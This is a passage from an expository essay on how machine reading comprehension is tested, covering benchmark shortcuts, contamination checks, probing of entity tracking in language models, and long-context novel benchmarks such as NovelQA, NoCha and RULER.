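| CNN news articles | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What, news articles | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |

In the Children's Book Test, a system gets 20 sentences of a story and must fill a gap in the 21st. For missing verbs, the network did slightly better without the story, presumably because the words around the gap were enough. The fifth test, bAbI, has 20 tasks built from tiny computer-generated stories. On one task, a network scored 91% without the story and 93% with it. On 14 of the 20 tasks, a network that never saw the real question was right more than half the time.

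Kaushik and Lipton thought SQuAD and the CNN test were well made by comparison. Scores on SQuAD collapsed when programs were given only the question or only the passage. Yet a year earlier, adding one sentence to the passages had also cut scores badly. The two results are compatible, because a program that matches words in the question to words in the passage also needs both. Removing the question or the passage can expose a bad test, but programs may still be able to use a shortcut on a test that passes this check.

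Exams for people have the same fault. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) describes a question for language learners about a charity, where the answer, "sick children", is obvious without reading the text. *Readability Research* (2021) mentions a practice, dating back to at least 1984, of trying questions on pilot readers and removing those they can answer without the passage. A bad question doesn't show that the people who got it right can't read, and the same caution should apply to machines. A shortcut makes a score weak evidence, but finding out whether a given system depends on the shortcut takes a further experiment like Jia and Liang's.

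### A hundred questions sorted by hand

Researchers can also read the questions and work out what each one requires. Chen and colleagues did this for 100 questions from the CNN test, in which a system supplies a name missing from a summary of a news article. They then checked which kinds of question their neural network had answered correctly.

| What the question required | Questions | Answered correctly |
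|---|---|---|
| Finding nearly the same words in the article | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue, such as a shared word | 19 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing would help, because software had confused the names | 8 | 3 |
| Ambiguous, or too hard for people | 17 | 1 |

The network answered 74 of the 100 sampled questions correctly, and 69 of those were in the first three rows. Only two of the 100 questions needed more than one sentence to answer. With a sample this small, the true share of such questions could be as high as 7%, but a system could clearly get a top score on this test without connecting one part of an article to another.

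The network's score did partly reflect reading ability, however. Its advantage over a simpler classifier came mainly from questions that paraphrased the article, where it got 39 of 41 right and the classifier got 32. In one of them, the article quoted the host of a golf tournament as saying that a player "wouldn't be playing here", and the question said that the player won't play at his tournament. Recognizing that these mean the same thing is a small part of reading. The CNN test measured that ability fairly well, but its score doesn't measure anything broader.

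### Looking for contamination

Contamination can also inflate a score. If a model's developers have published its training data, researchers can search it for long runs of words from the test. For a closed model, they can supply the first half of a test question and see whether the model completes it word for word. They can also write fresh questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. None of these methods is conclusive. A search can miss a paraphrase or a translation, a model may have learned from a question that it can't reproduce, and a score may drop because the fresh questions are harder.

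Kaushik and Lipton's question-only check can also help detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised the answers should be able to give them without the passage. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) includes such a check on four models from the OLMo family, which the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence develops with open training data. Without the passage, the models correctly answered between 2.4% and 5.8% of the questions from the original SQuAD, and between 2.8% and 9.3% of those from HotpotQA.

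The same check gave 52% to 56% on SQuAD 2.0 and 36% to 61% on BoolQ, but those figures are weak evidence of memory. The instructions let the models reply "unanswerable", which is the correct answer to about half of SQuAD 2.0's questions. BoolQ's questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would get about half right.

Memorised answers can explain only a small part of a high score on SQuAD for these OLMo models. The models are fairly small, though, and larger ones retain much more of what is in Wikipedia. A right answer without the passage doesn't prove contamination, because some questions, such as what makes rain fall, can be answered with school physics. A model that can't recall an answer from the question alone might still benefit from having trained on the same question and paragraph together, which this check wouldn't detect.

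### Comprehension defined by what a reader should know

These experiments each find a fault in an existing test. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) criticized how researchers design the tests. They worked at Elemental Cognition, the company of David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson project. They thought researchers kept collecting questions because they looked hard, without first deciding what a reader should understand from the text. People who write questions also skip whatever seems obvious, which a machine may not understand.

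Dunietz and colleagues proposed to start with a list. For a short story, drawing on psychological research into what people attend to as they read, they ask for four kinds of content:

- where people and things are, and how that changes
- what happens, in what order, and how long each state of affairs lasts
- how one event or state physically leads to another
- how the characters' beliefs, wishes and feelings lead to what they do

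In one of their stories, a dog named Rover runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain and runs straight back in. A full answer about Rover's motive compares what he did with what he might have done instead. If he goes in, he will be inside, where rain doesn't fall. If he stays out, he will get wet, and most dogs prefer to stay dry. Each step rests on either the story or general knowledge, and a marker can check the steps one by one. Under this approach, the question "Why did Mr. Thompson slap his pocket?" becomes "Why did he slap it, rather than carry on with what he was doing?"

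To test an existing system, the researchers wrote 201 multiple-choice questions on two stories from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese school students. In one story, a man promises to guide a driver, Mr. Green, to a hotel but tricks him into driving to the man's own house. The researchers worded every question in at least two ways to catch answers that were right by luck. They gave the questions to XLNet, a language model from 2019 that scored about 82% on the RACE exams themselves.

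XLNet got 37% of the new questions right, against 15% for guessing and an average of 96% for two colleagues without technical degrees. When it had to get every wording of a question right, it scored 20% and the colleagues 93%. If its successes on the two wordings had been independent, it would have got both right about 14% of the time (0.37 × 0.37). Its actual score was only a little higher, which suggests that it seldom had a stable representation of what had happened to Mr. Green.

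The pilot was small, with two stories and two human readers, and the question-writers designed the wrong options to mislead, often by using words from the passage. XLNet is also several generations old, so the 37% result can't be applied to systems in use today. The proposal remains more useful than the result, because a list of required content gives a reason to include a question whose answer is obvious. Dunietz and colleagues present the list as a minimum for comprehension. It leaves out, for instance, the point of the story and whether the story resembles others.

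### How a probe works

A probe is a small, separate program that researchers train to predict a fact from the vectors a language model produces as it processes a text. They freeze the language model first so that only the probe learns. If a very simple probe can predict that a chest is empty when the text says only that someone took out the key, the vectors probably already contain that information, which is some evidence of modelling.

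In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) probed the language models BART and T5 on two kinds of text. The first consisted of instructions for pouring, draining and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and opened with a description such as "the first beaker has 2 green". The second came from TextWorld, which generates text-based games with rooms, keys and chests.

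For the beakers, they took the vectors of the words that first described a beaker and averaged them into one vector v. They wrote out each thing that the beaker might contain at the end, such as "the first beaker has 1 red", and had the same language model turn that sentence into a vector e. The probe scored each possibility as

eᵀWv

where W is the table of numbers that the probe learns, and it chose the possibility with the highest score. Since this only multiplies and adds, the probe had little capacity to work out the pouring and draining by itself.

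With T5's vectors, the probe correctly gave the final contents of 75.5% of the beakers. But most beakers hadn't changed, so assuming that none had would have been right for 62.7%. A network with random weights got 64.9%. In the games, the probe was right about 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects, against 81.8% for always giving the most common state. It got the whole scene right for only 14.3% of the beaker texts and 53.8% of the games.

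Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster, who later built their own test of this ability, objected that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases. The figures support them, since 62.7% of the beakers hadn't changed, but trivial cases don't account for all of the accuracy. Even if the probe was right on every unchanged beaker, it must also have been right on about a third of the changed ones (12.8 of the 37.3 in every hundred beakers).

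A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues tested whether the models used it by altering the vectors. They took two texts with the same opening, one in which the first beaker is drained and one in which the second is. They then copied the second beaker's vectors from the second text into the first. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but the altered vectors should represent that situation. After the change, 75.4% of T5's next instructions made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% for the unaltered first text. BART's figure rose from 20.4% to 57.7%.

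I would put more weight on this result than on the accuracy figures, because it shows that these networks used a record of the beakers' contents to generate the next words. Li and colleagues offered it as a reply to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had argued that a system trained on text alone can't learn meaning because it has no access to the world outside language. The result answers the strongest form of that claim for worlds with a handful of objects. Bender and Koller's examples were much richer, and Li and colleagues did not settle those cases.

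### Objects in boxes and stories

In Kim and Schuster's test, a system reads a description of what seven boxes contain, followed by up to twelve operations, such as putting a watch into Box 1 or moving an apple from Box 0, and then has to say what a box contains at the end. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), which uses the same test, reports results separately by how many operations affected that box. If none did, a system can copy the answer from the opening description, so a single average would obscure how well it tracks changes.

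*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes the early findings as divided, with models of GPT-3's size still struggling. Kim and Schuster found that models trained on ordinary text failed to track entities even with 175 billion parameters, and that the ability first appeared in GPT-3.5, which had also been trained on a lot of computer code.

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) suspected that the boxes were the problem, since following them is more like running a program than reading. They wrote templates for short, readable stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. Names, objects and places varied at random, so the exact stories couldn't have been in any training data. They also recruited 48 people, which earlier studies of this kind hadn't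 done.

People named the right place 75.3% of the time, and chose it from given options 79.3% of the time. They named the right place 87.2% of the time when there was one object in one place, but 65.0% of the time when three objects moved among three places. Drożdż and Heilbron cite older research on "good-enough" reading, according to which people often don't build a detailed model of a text either.

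To test models that hadn't been trained to answer questions, the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to a right and a wrong continuation of the story. On this measure, a model with 410 million parameters did about as well as people, and one with 12 billion reached 89.6%. Two models of about 70 billion parameters were almost always right at every level of difficulty. Replacing the objects with invented words or improbable things made little difference, so the models weren't simply guessing where such objects usually go.

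The headline finding makes the comparison with people look more even than it is. People had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, while a model can draw on every word of the story as it answers. The result for small models also depends on the easier format. When models had to name the place themselves, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions got 65.6%, although the models' average includes a harder level that people didn't face. Models may also be able to find where an object ends up by picking the last place mentioned along with it, which will often be the answer. The experiment controlled for how recently an object had appeared, which is not quite the same as controlling for this shortcut.

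In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), including Kim and Schuster, examined the internal workings of models doing the boxes test. They wanted to know whether a model updates a record of all the boxes as it reads, or works out the contents of one box when the question arrives. The question is an unfinished sentence, "Box 1 contains the", so they examined the vector of its last word.

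Tang and colleagues trained one set of probes to identify where each object was, whichever box the sentence named, and another to identify only whether an object was in the named box. In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained heavily on code, the first set was right less than 30% of the time for objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 12% for guessing. The second set was right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model seems to have gathered information about the named box at the end, without keeping an up-to-date record of the others. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the record could exist in a form that a simple probe can't detect. But they also looked for intermediate states of the box at successive layers, and didn't find them in order there either.

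They also found that when the text said to remove the jar from Box 2, the model attached something like a "removed" label to the jar, which made the model less likely to mention a jar in any box. This did no harm in the original test, because no object appeared twice. But it should cause errors if Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill and someone removes the one from Box 0. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 such examples. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the pill in Box 3 in 56% of them, and Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, did so in 27%.

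They tried two other situations. In one, the text described removing a hat from a box that didn't contain it, and the models wrongly omitted the hat from the contents of the box that did, in 84% and 49% of cases. A person might also hesitate over that instruction, so I find the pill example more convincing. In the other, someone removed a peach and later put a peach back. The smaller model failed in 62% of these cases and the larger one in only 1%. Cancelling the label inside the network often restored the missing object in the pill and hat examples, which is good evidence that the label caused the error.

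These findings are more compatible with those of Li and colleagues than they seem. BART and T5 have an encoder, which processes a text in both directions, so the vectors for "the first beaker has 2 green" can reflect a later instruction to drain it. CodeLlama and Llama process text from left to right, so the vector for an early word can't reflect anything after it. Such a model has to keep its record in the vectors for later words or reconstruct it when needed, which it can do because the whole text is still in the context window.

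Whether this counts as a situation model depends on how strictly the term is defined. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) repeats the usual example from psychology, that someone who reads "the fish ate the worm" knows the worm is now dead. Models can supply many such facts when a question requires them. The box experiments suggest that at least some models don't maintain a running account, and that the method they use instead leads to particular, predictable mistakes. Tang and colleagues had the models answer without writing out intermediate steps. They expect that writing out the steps, as many current systems do, would help because each step would cover less text.

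### Whether right answers could ever be enough

Some people would deny that a machine understood a text no matter how well it did on tests like these. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o outperformed human participants on several parts of a reading test, but it calls the models' "true comprehension" debatable and attributes their accuracy to statistical associations. If that judgement is about the models, some possible test result ought to count against it.

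The same answers can come from very different causes. *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (2020) observes that a conversation test like Turing's can establish that a machine has an ability without explaining how it understands a text. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation. It would pass any such test just by looking up replies, so behaviour alone can't prove understanding.

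Turing's answer was that we judge each other by behaviour. Nobody inspects a child's brain before accepting that she has followed *Farmer Boy*. *Reading Comprehension Ability Test* (Miao, Lin and colleagues, 2019) applies this view to reading. It proposes a test that runs from basic facts through inference to intent and feeling, which a machine passes if nobody can distinguish its comprehension from a person's. Block's machine is also impossible to build. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe, so a real machine that copes with new questions must be doing something other than looking them up.

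I think that reply holds for lookup tables but not for shortcuts. A system can answer thousands of new SQuAD questions by matching words, because the questions are new only in their details. A test needs the kind of variety Jia and Liang introduced, where a shortcut and a good method give different answers. Dunietz and colleagues add that a test score justifies more assumptions about a person than about a machine. We know a good deal about how people answer multiple-choice questions correctly, and much of it doesn't apply to a neural network. The same conclusion may therefore require a more varied test for a machine than for a child.

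Besides testing a network, researchers can alter one of its vectors and watch the next sentence change, which they can't do with a reader of *Farmer Boy*. The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. For example, no one had thought to put a second pill in Box 3 until Tang and colleagues saw how the model handled removals.

Experiments can therefore settle much of the disagreement. Researchers can test whether a system needs the passage, whether one irrelevant sentence changes its answer, whether it can say why Rover went inside in two different wordings, and whether it keeps track of both pills. People who disagree about machine understanding should be able to agree on those results, and on which ones matter to a lawyer or doctor who wants to use the system.

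The remaining question is what "understand" means. Suppose a later model gets all the boxes right, in every arrangement anyone can devise, but still works out each answer only when asked. One person may say it understands the text because it can answer any question about the situation. Another may say that understanding requires having a picture of the boxes before the question comes. Both would expect the same score on the next test, so another benchmark won't settle their disagreement, just as it wouldn't settle Searle's dispute with Kurzweil.

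## Tests on novels and other long texts

Machines had passed the human scores on SQuAD by 2019, but each of its passages is shorter than a page. A novel is harder to understand because a remark in chapter 2 may make sense only after a confession in chapter 30, and the reader has to connect the two without knowing in advance that the remark matters.

Longer context windows made it practical to test models on whole books. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) describes how they grew from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, and in some cases a million. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens.

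### Questions written from plot summaries

DeepMind had built a test on whole books several years earlier. In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) collected 1,567 books and film scripts, averaging about 60,000 tokens. They paid online workers to write questions from Wikipedia's plot summaries, without seeing the stories. A worker who has only a summary can't base a question on one sentence of the book, and is more likely to ask about relationships and motives. One question about *Ghostbusters II* is how Oscar is related to Dana. The worker could read in the summary that he is her son. In the script, a man makes faces at a baby and compliments Dana on her good-looking kid, and the reader has to infer the relationship.

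Kočiský and colleagues thought the full task was too hard for the neural networks of 2017, so they also offered an easier version that replaced the story with its summary. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, used only the summaries, which are about a hundredth as long as the stories. A model's NarrativeQA score may therefore not measure how well it reads books. The human baseline doesn't measure this either, because Kočiský and colleagues obtained it by comparing the answers of two workers who had read only the summary.

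### Books the model already knows

The books in NarrativeQA came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright works. A language model's training data probably includes many of these books, as well as essays and study guides about them, so the model may be able to answer questions about a plot without being given the text.

For *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024), annotators, mostly students of English literature, wrote 2,305 questions about 89 novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Murder on the Orient Express*. The researchers put the questions to language models with and without the book. Given four options, GPT-4 picked the right answer 60.9% of the time without the book and 71.8% with it. Guessing would have scored 25%, so most of GPT-4's advantage over guessing came from what it had learned in training.

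This comparison somewhat understates what GPT-4 could get from a book. The novels averaged more than 200,000 tokens, but GPT-4's context window held only 128,000, so Wang and colleagues had to cut the ends off the longer ones. Claude 2.1, which had a 200,000-token window, gained more from the text. Its score rose from 51.8% to 66.8% on multiple-choice questions, and from 22.4% to 46.0% when it had to answer in its own words.

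Changing the names in a famous novel doesn't reliably stop a model from recognising it. In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska, Thai and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels in which another research team had changed the names. The model recognised the original novels and identified which names had changed.

### One fact in a long filler text

Using a made-up fact avoids the problem of famous books. In the "needle in a haystack" test, researchers insert a sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345" into a long series of unrelated essays and ask for the number. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models in *RULER*, and the models did this almost perfectly, so the test was already saturated in 2024.

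Hsieh and colleagues built 13 tasks, most of them harder. Some texts contain several magic numbers, and the model has to return the right one, or all of them. Another text states that X1 = 12345, much later that X2 = X1, and later still that X3 = X2, and the model has to list every variable equal to 12345. Other tasks ask for the most frequent words in a long list, or hide a SQuAD paragraph among irrelevant ones.

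RULER, a benchmark for long inputs, defined a model's effective length as the longest input on which its average score stayed above what an older model, Llama 2 7B, scored on 4,000 tokens. All 17 models tested had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half met this standard at 32,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro still met it at 128,000, the longest input in the test.

A model can find the magic number by looking for words from the question. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by using questions that share no useful words with the hidden sentence. In one example, the hidden sentence states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To find the sentence, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but only 69.7% on texts of 32,000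 tokens. Models did much better on long texts when the question repeated words from the hidden sentence.

Modarressi and colleagues count a text length as effective if a model keeps at least 85% of its short-text score. For GPT-4o, that threshold is 84.4%, which it met up to about 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of its advertised 128,000. Models can use more of their advertised window accurately on some tasks than on others, so a single "effective length" can mislead almost as much as the advertised figure.

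### True and false claims about new novels

Filler texts have no plot, so Karpinska and colleagues built a test called NoCha from real novels. Twenty-three people who had recently read new fiction wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. Each pair had one true and one false claim about the same event or character. All but four of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models' training data probably contained little about them.

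One pair of claims on the NoCha website concerns *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the key is actually the cure for a poison.

A model receives the whole book and one claim at a time. It gets credit for a pair only if it labels the true claim as true and the false claim as false. Suppose that a reader judges any one claim correctly with probability a, and that mistakes on the two claims are independent. The probability of getting the pair right is then

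a × a = a²

Guessing gets 50% of claims and 25% of pairs right. A reader who judges 80% of claims correctly gets 64% of pairs right, and getting 90% of pairs right requires judging 95% of claims correctly. A model that always answers "true" gets half the claims right but none of the pairs.

GPT-4o scored highest, judging both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs. It was right about 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got 58.8% of pairs right, so it gave both claims in a pair the same label slightly more often than chance would predict. The open models all scored below 25%, and some clearly favoured one label. One version of Gemma, with an advertised context window of 10 million tokens, accepted 77.5% of the true claims but rejected only 18.7% of the false ones, and got 7.5% of pairs right.

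Pairs can also reveal that a model's account of the story is inconsistent. One model rejected the true claim about Nusis, giving the incorrect reason that the key had not come from a wooden chest. The false claim mentions the same chest, but the model did not object to it there. A reader with a stable situation model would have answered the same way about the chest both times.

Karpinska and colleagues compared their scores with published results on 128,000-token filler texts:

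| Model | Single hidden fact | All RULER tasks | NoCha pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not listed | 94.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Command R | 98% | 76.0% | 19.6% |

The scores aren't directly comparable, because random guessing gets 25% on NoCha and almost nothing on the other two, and the GPT-4 Turbo results come from two different versions. Even so, Command R found a number in 128,000 tokens of text almost every time but did worse than random guessing on novels of about that length.

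### What makes scores fall

Longer books may have harder plots, so comparing scores on long and short books doesn't isolate the effect of length. Karpinska and colleagues avoided this problem by using four collections of short stories. They tested the same claims twice, once with only the relevant story (about 21,000 tokens) and once with the whole collection (about 129,000). The other stories had nothing to do with the claims, so a person could have skipped them. Claude 3 Opus's score fell by as much as 44.5 percentage points with the whole collection. Scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell less, and those for the Gemini models hardly changed.

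Wang and colleagues found that accuracy also fell when the evidence came after the first 100,000 tokens of a novel. Part of GPT-4's drop occurred because the researchers had cut off any text that didn't fit in its context window, so the short-story experiment is better evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that length lowers performance even when a model has found the evidence it needs.

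The content of the extra text also affects scores. According to *UNREAL* (2026), passages that a search had selected as relevant to the question lowered scores on NoLiMa more than the same number of random passages, even though the right passage was always included. Novels contain many passages that seem relevant to a question, because the same characters meet, quarrel and travel repeatedly.

Questions also get harder when the evidence is spread through a book. For 121 of the NoCha pairs, Karpinska and colleagues had readers judge how much of the book someone would have to read to check the claims.

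| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Average score of the closed models |
|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| The book as a whole | 47.9% | 41.6% |

They also tried giving GPT-4o only the 50 excerpts that best matched the words of the claim, on average 17% of the book. It then got 73% of the pairs that depended on a sentence or two, but 41% of those that depended on the whole book. The 73% is imprecise because it comes from only 15 pairs. Still, the difference makes sense, because a search can find one revealing sentence but helps much less when a claim depends on, for example, how a friendship changes over thirty chapters.

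NovelQA shows a larger gap of the same kind, but about half of it comes from counting questions. Answering in its own words, GPT-4 got 64% of the questions that depended on one place in the book and 33% of those that depended on several. More than half of the second group ask how many times something happens, such as how often Kitty kisses Walter in *The Painted Veil*, and GPT-4 got only 21% of these right. Without the counting questions, its score on the second group is about 49%, still below its score on the first.

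Models also make errors about facts that a novel implies but never states. In *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, Emily is pregnant in 1966, and the father could be either of two men. Much later in the book, one of them, John, tells Emily's granddaughter Annie that he is her grandfather. A reader can conclude that John was the father of Emily's baby. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected that claim on the grounds that the text never explicitly names the father. To get this right, the model had to connect two distant scenes and draw a conclusion that neither one states.

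The closed models also did worse on books set in invented worlds. They got 56.4% of pairs right for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for fantasy and other speculative books. Length can't fully explain these differences, since the historical novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can fall back on general knowledge when a story takes place in the real world. In speculative fiction, more has to be learned from the book itself, such as what a reagents key is in *The Tainted Cup*.

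Models sometimes label a claim correctly despite misreading the book. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for books they had read themselves. When GPT-4o had labelled a claim correctly, its explanation was wrong 21.7% of the time (15 of 69), compared with 65.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. One false claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* describes Owen as Trey's cousin, when he is Sonya's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly rejected the claim but missed this error, and wrongly objected that Owen wasn't really trying to solve the mystery.

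### How well people do

| Test | Human score | Who answered | Best model in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelQA | 97% with options, 90% in their own words | Students who had read the novels, on 100 questions about 5 books | 71.8% and 53.7% |
| NoCha | 97.4% of single claims | One reader for each of 6 books, on 152 claims | About 77% of single claims |
| LongBench v2 | 53.7% | Reviewers with search tools, who could give up after 15 minutes | 57.7% |

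People often compare NoCha's human score on single claims with the models' scores on pairs, which exaggerates the gap. The human readers agreed with the answer key on 148 of 152 claims. If those claims formed 76 complete pairs, the readers got 72 to 74 pairs right, or 95% to 97%, depending on whether their four mistakes fell in different pairs. GPT-4o is still far behind, with 55.8% of pairs right. On single claims, the readers were wrong 2.6% of the time and GPT-4o about 23%. The human error rate is uncertain, because four mistakes in 152 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 7%.

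The students in NovelQA answered the questions first in their own words and then with multiple-choice options, so they may have done better the second time partly because they had already thought about the questions. They were also people who study novels, rather than average readers.

LongBench v2 gives a different impression. It has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, including novels, legal documents, financial reports and computer code. Bai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out its reasoning before answering, beat the human experts by four points. But the experts had little time to read. For the questions on literary novels, the median book had 72,000 words, which would take almost five hours to read at 250 words a minute, and the median expert spent eight and a half minutes.

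The way Bai and colleagues chose the questions also lowered the human score. If a reviewer answered a question correctly within three minutes, its writer had to make it harder. Writers also had to revise questions that three language models all got right, although o1-preview wasn't one of the three. The 53.7% is a reasonable measure of how well an educated person can search an unfamiliar document in a hurry, but it has little bearing on how well people understand books they have read.

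### Newer models and ageing tests

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since, so their scores on NoCha and NovelQA don't show the limits of the best models of 2026. The simplest tests, however, clearly no longer separate strong models. Models had saturated single-fact search in 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 94.4% on RULER that year left little room for improvement at 128,000 tokens. None of the other 2024 scores was close to its test's maximum.

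NoLiMa is still hard for small models, though much larger ones may do far better. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two models that can run on a single graphics card. As the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% to 17.2% and Qwen3-4B's from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a question-answering task from RULER, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% and Qwen3-4B's from 85.2% to 75.4%. Changing how Qwen2.5-7B represents the positions of words raised its NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5%, so part of the weakness lay in how the model located the relevant sentence.

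*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a harder version of NoLiMa, with texts of up to a million characters, in which a model has to cite the sentence that supports its answer. This addresses the problem of right answers with wrong explanations, because a lucky guess can't get full credit. Fiction.liveBench uses stories from a website for amateur writers. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark's questions depend on what characters know, the order of events and things the text only implies. They resemble the questions about the lost wallet, but there are only 36, so a single answer changes the score by almost three points.

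Tests on new novels can also become less reliable as the books age, because a model trained in 2026 may have seen reviews, fan discussions or pirated copies of a book from 2023. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of their claims private and have promised to add new books. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, released the code and data for their own test on novels, which lets anyone check the results but also makes the questions more likely to end up in training data.

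### What it would take to answer reliably

People who forecast or bet on machine reading often say that a system will answer questions about a new novel "reliably", which can mean very different error rates. GPT-4o's 23% error rate on single claims is clearly too high to count as reliable. If mistakes were independent, GPT-4o would judge ten claims in a row correctly about 7% of the time, and a person with the error rate of NoCha's readers would do so about 77% of the time.

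Nobody should require perfection, since attentive readers and the people who write answer keys both make mistakes. Bai and colleagues checked 70 of their own questions and found problems with two, so they estimate that about 3% of the test is faulty. An error limit of 5% seems reasonable for single true-or-false claims. It is about twice the error rate of NoCha's readers and corresponds to judging both claims correctly in roughly 90% of pairs. A lawyer relying on the answers might want a stricter limit, and someone who only wants to remember who a character is could accept a looser one.

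The limit should apply separately to questions that depend on the whole book. Otherwise, a system could average below 5% error on a test made up mostly of questions answerable from a single sentence, while getting every difficult inference wrong. It would also make sense to count an answer as wrong if its explanation is wrong. Under that rule, GPT-4o would have received credit for roughly 60% of claims rather than 77%.

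Showing that a system meets the limit takes many questions. A system that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 16% chance of answering all 36 questions on Fiction.liveBench correctly. A test would need about 60 questions, all answered correctly, to bring that chance below 5%, and more if the system makes any mistakes. The questions should come from several novels, because one misunderstanding about a character can cause many wrong answers about the same book.

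## Tests of searching for and combining sources

In NoCha and NovelQA, researchers gave the model the one book that contained the answer. A doctor with a question about a drug first has to find the right papers among several million, and may then need to combine information from three of them. If a system fails at this task, a single score doesn't show whether the problem was in searching or reading.

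### Matching words and matching vectors

Rare words are better clues than common ones, so a program that searches by matching words gives each word a weight such as

log(N / n)

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 100,000 documents, a word that appears in 10 of them has a weight of 9.2, and a word that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.7. A document's score is roughly the sum of the weights of the query words it contains. BM25, the standard version, also corrects for repeated words and long documents.

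Search engines can do well with little understanding of a page because the person searching does the reading. In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, Marcus and Davis point out that a program can guess that a page containing "George", "Martha" and "Battle of Yorktown" is probably about George Washington without knowing anything about marriage or revolutionary wars. A program that has to answer a question itself needs more than a page on the right general topic.

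Word matching also misses documents that make the same point in different words, which is the problem that vector search tries to solve. A neural network learns in training to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The program then ranks the passages by a measure such as the cosine of the angle between the query's vector q and the passage's vector d:

q·d / (|q| |d|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A good network should give "betrayed his teacher" and "sold out his teacher" nearly the same vector.

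Kurzweil announced Google's Talk to Books at the TED conference in early 2018, near the end of the decade in which he had expected computers to read on their own. Its answers depended on a question's wording, though searching by vectors should have made wording matter less. When Marcus and Davis asked it a question about Judas, nine of the twenty answers were about Micah the Ephraimite, a much more obscure biblical figure. As they reworded the question, Judas disappeared from the answers. When they asked about "30 coins" instead of pieces of silver, the top answer was that nobody knows who Jingwan's teacher was.

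Talk to Books also couldn't combine sentences. Marcus and Davis asked it who the oldest Supreme Court justice was in 1980. A person can work out from Wikipedia in a couple of minutes that it was William Brennan, but the program failed, apparently because no sentence in its books gave the answer. Two critics chose these questions, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate. But a program that only returns existing sentences will fail on any question that no single sentence answers.

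### Recall at k

Recall at k measures the quality of a search without involving a reader. It is the share of the relevant documents in a collection that appear among the first k results. Suppose six documents contain evidence for an answer, and a search puts two of them in its top 5 and five in its top 100. Recall at 5 is then 2/6, or 33%, and recall at 100 is 5/6, or 83%. Even a perfect search could reach a recall at 5 of only 83%, because five results can't include all six documents.

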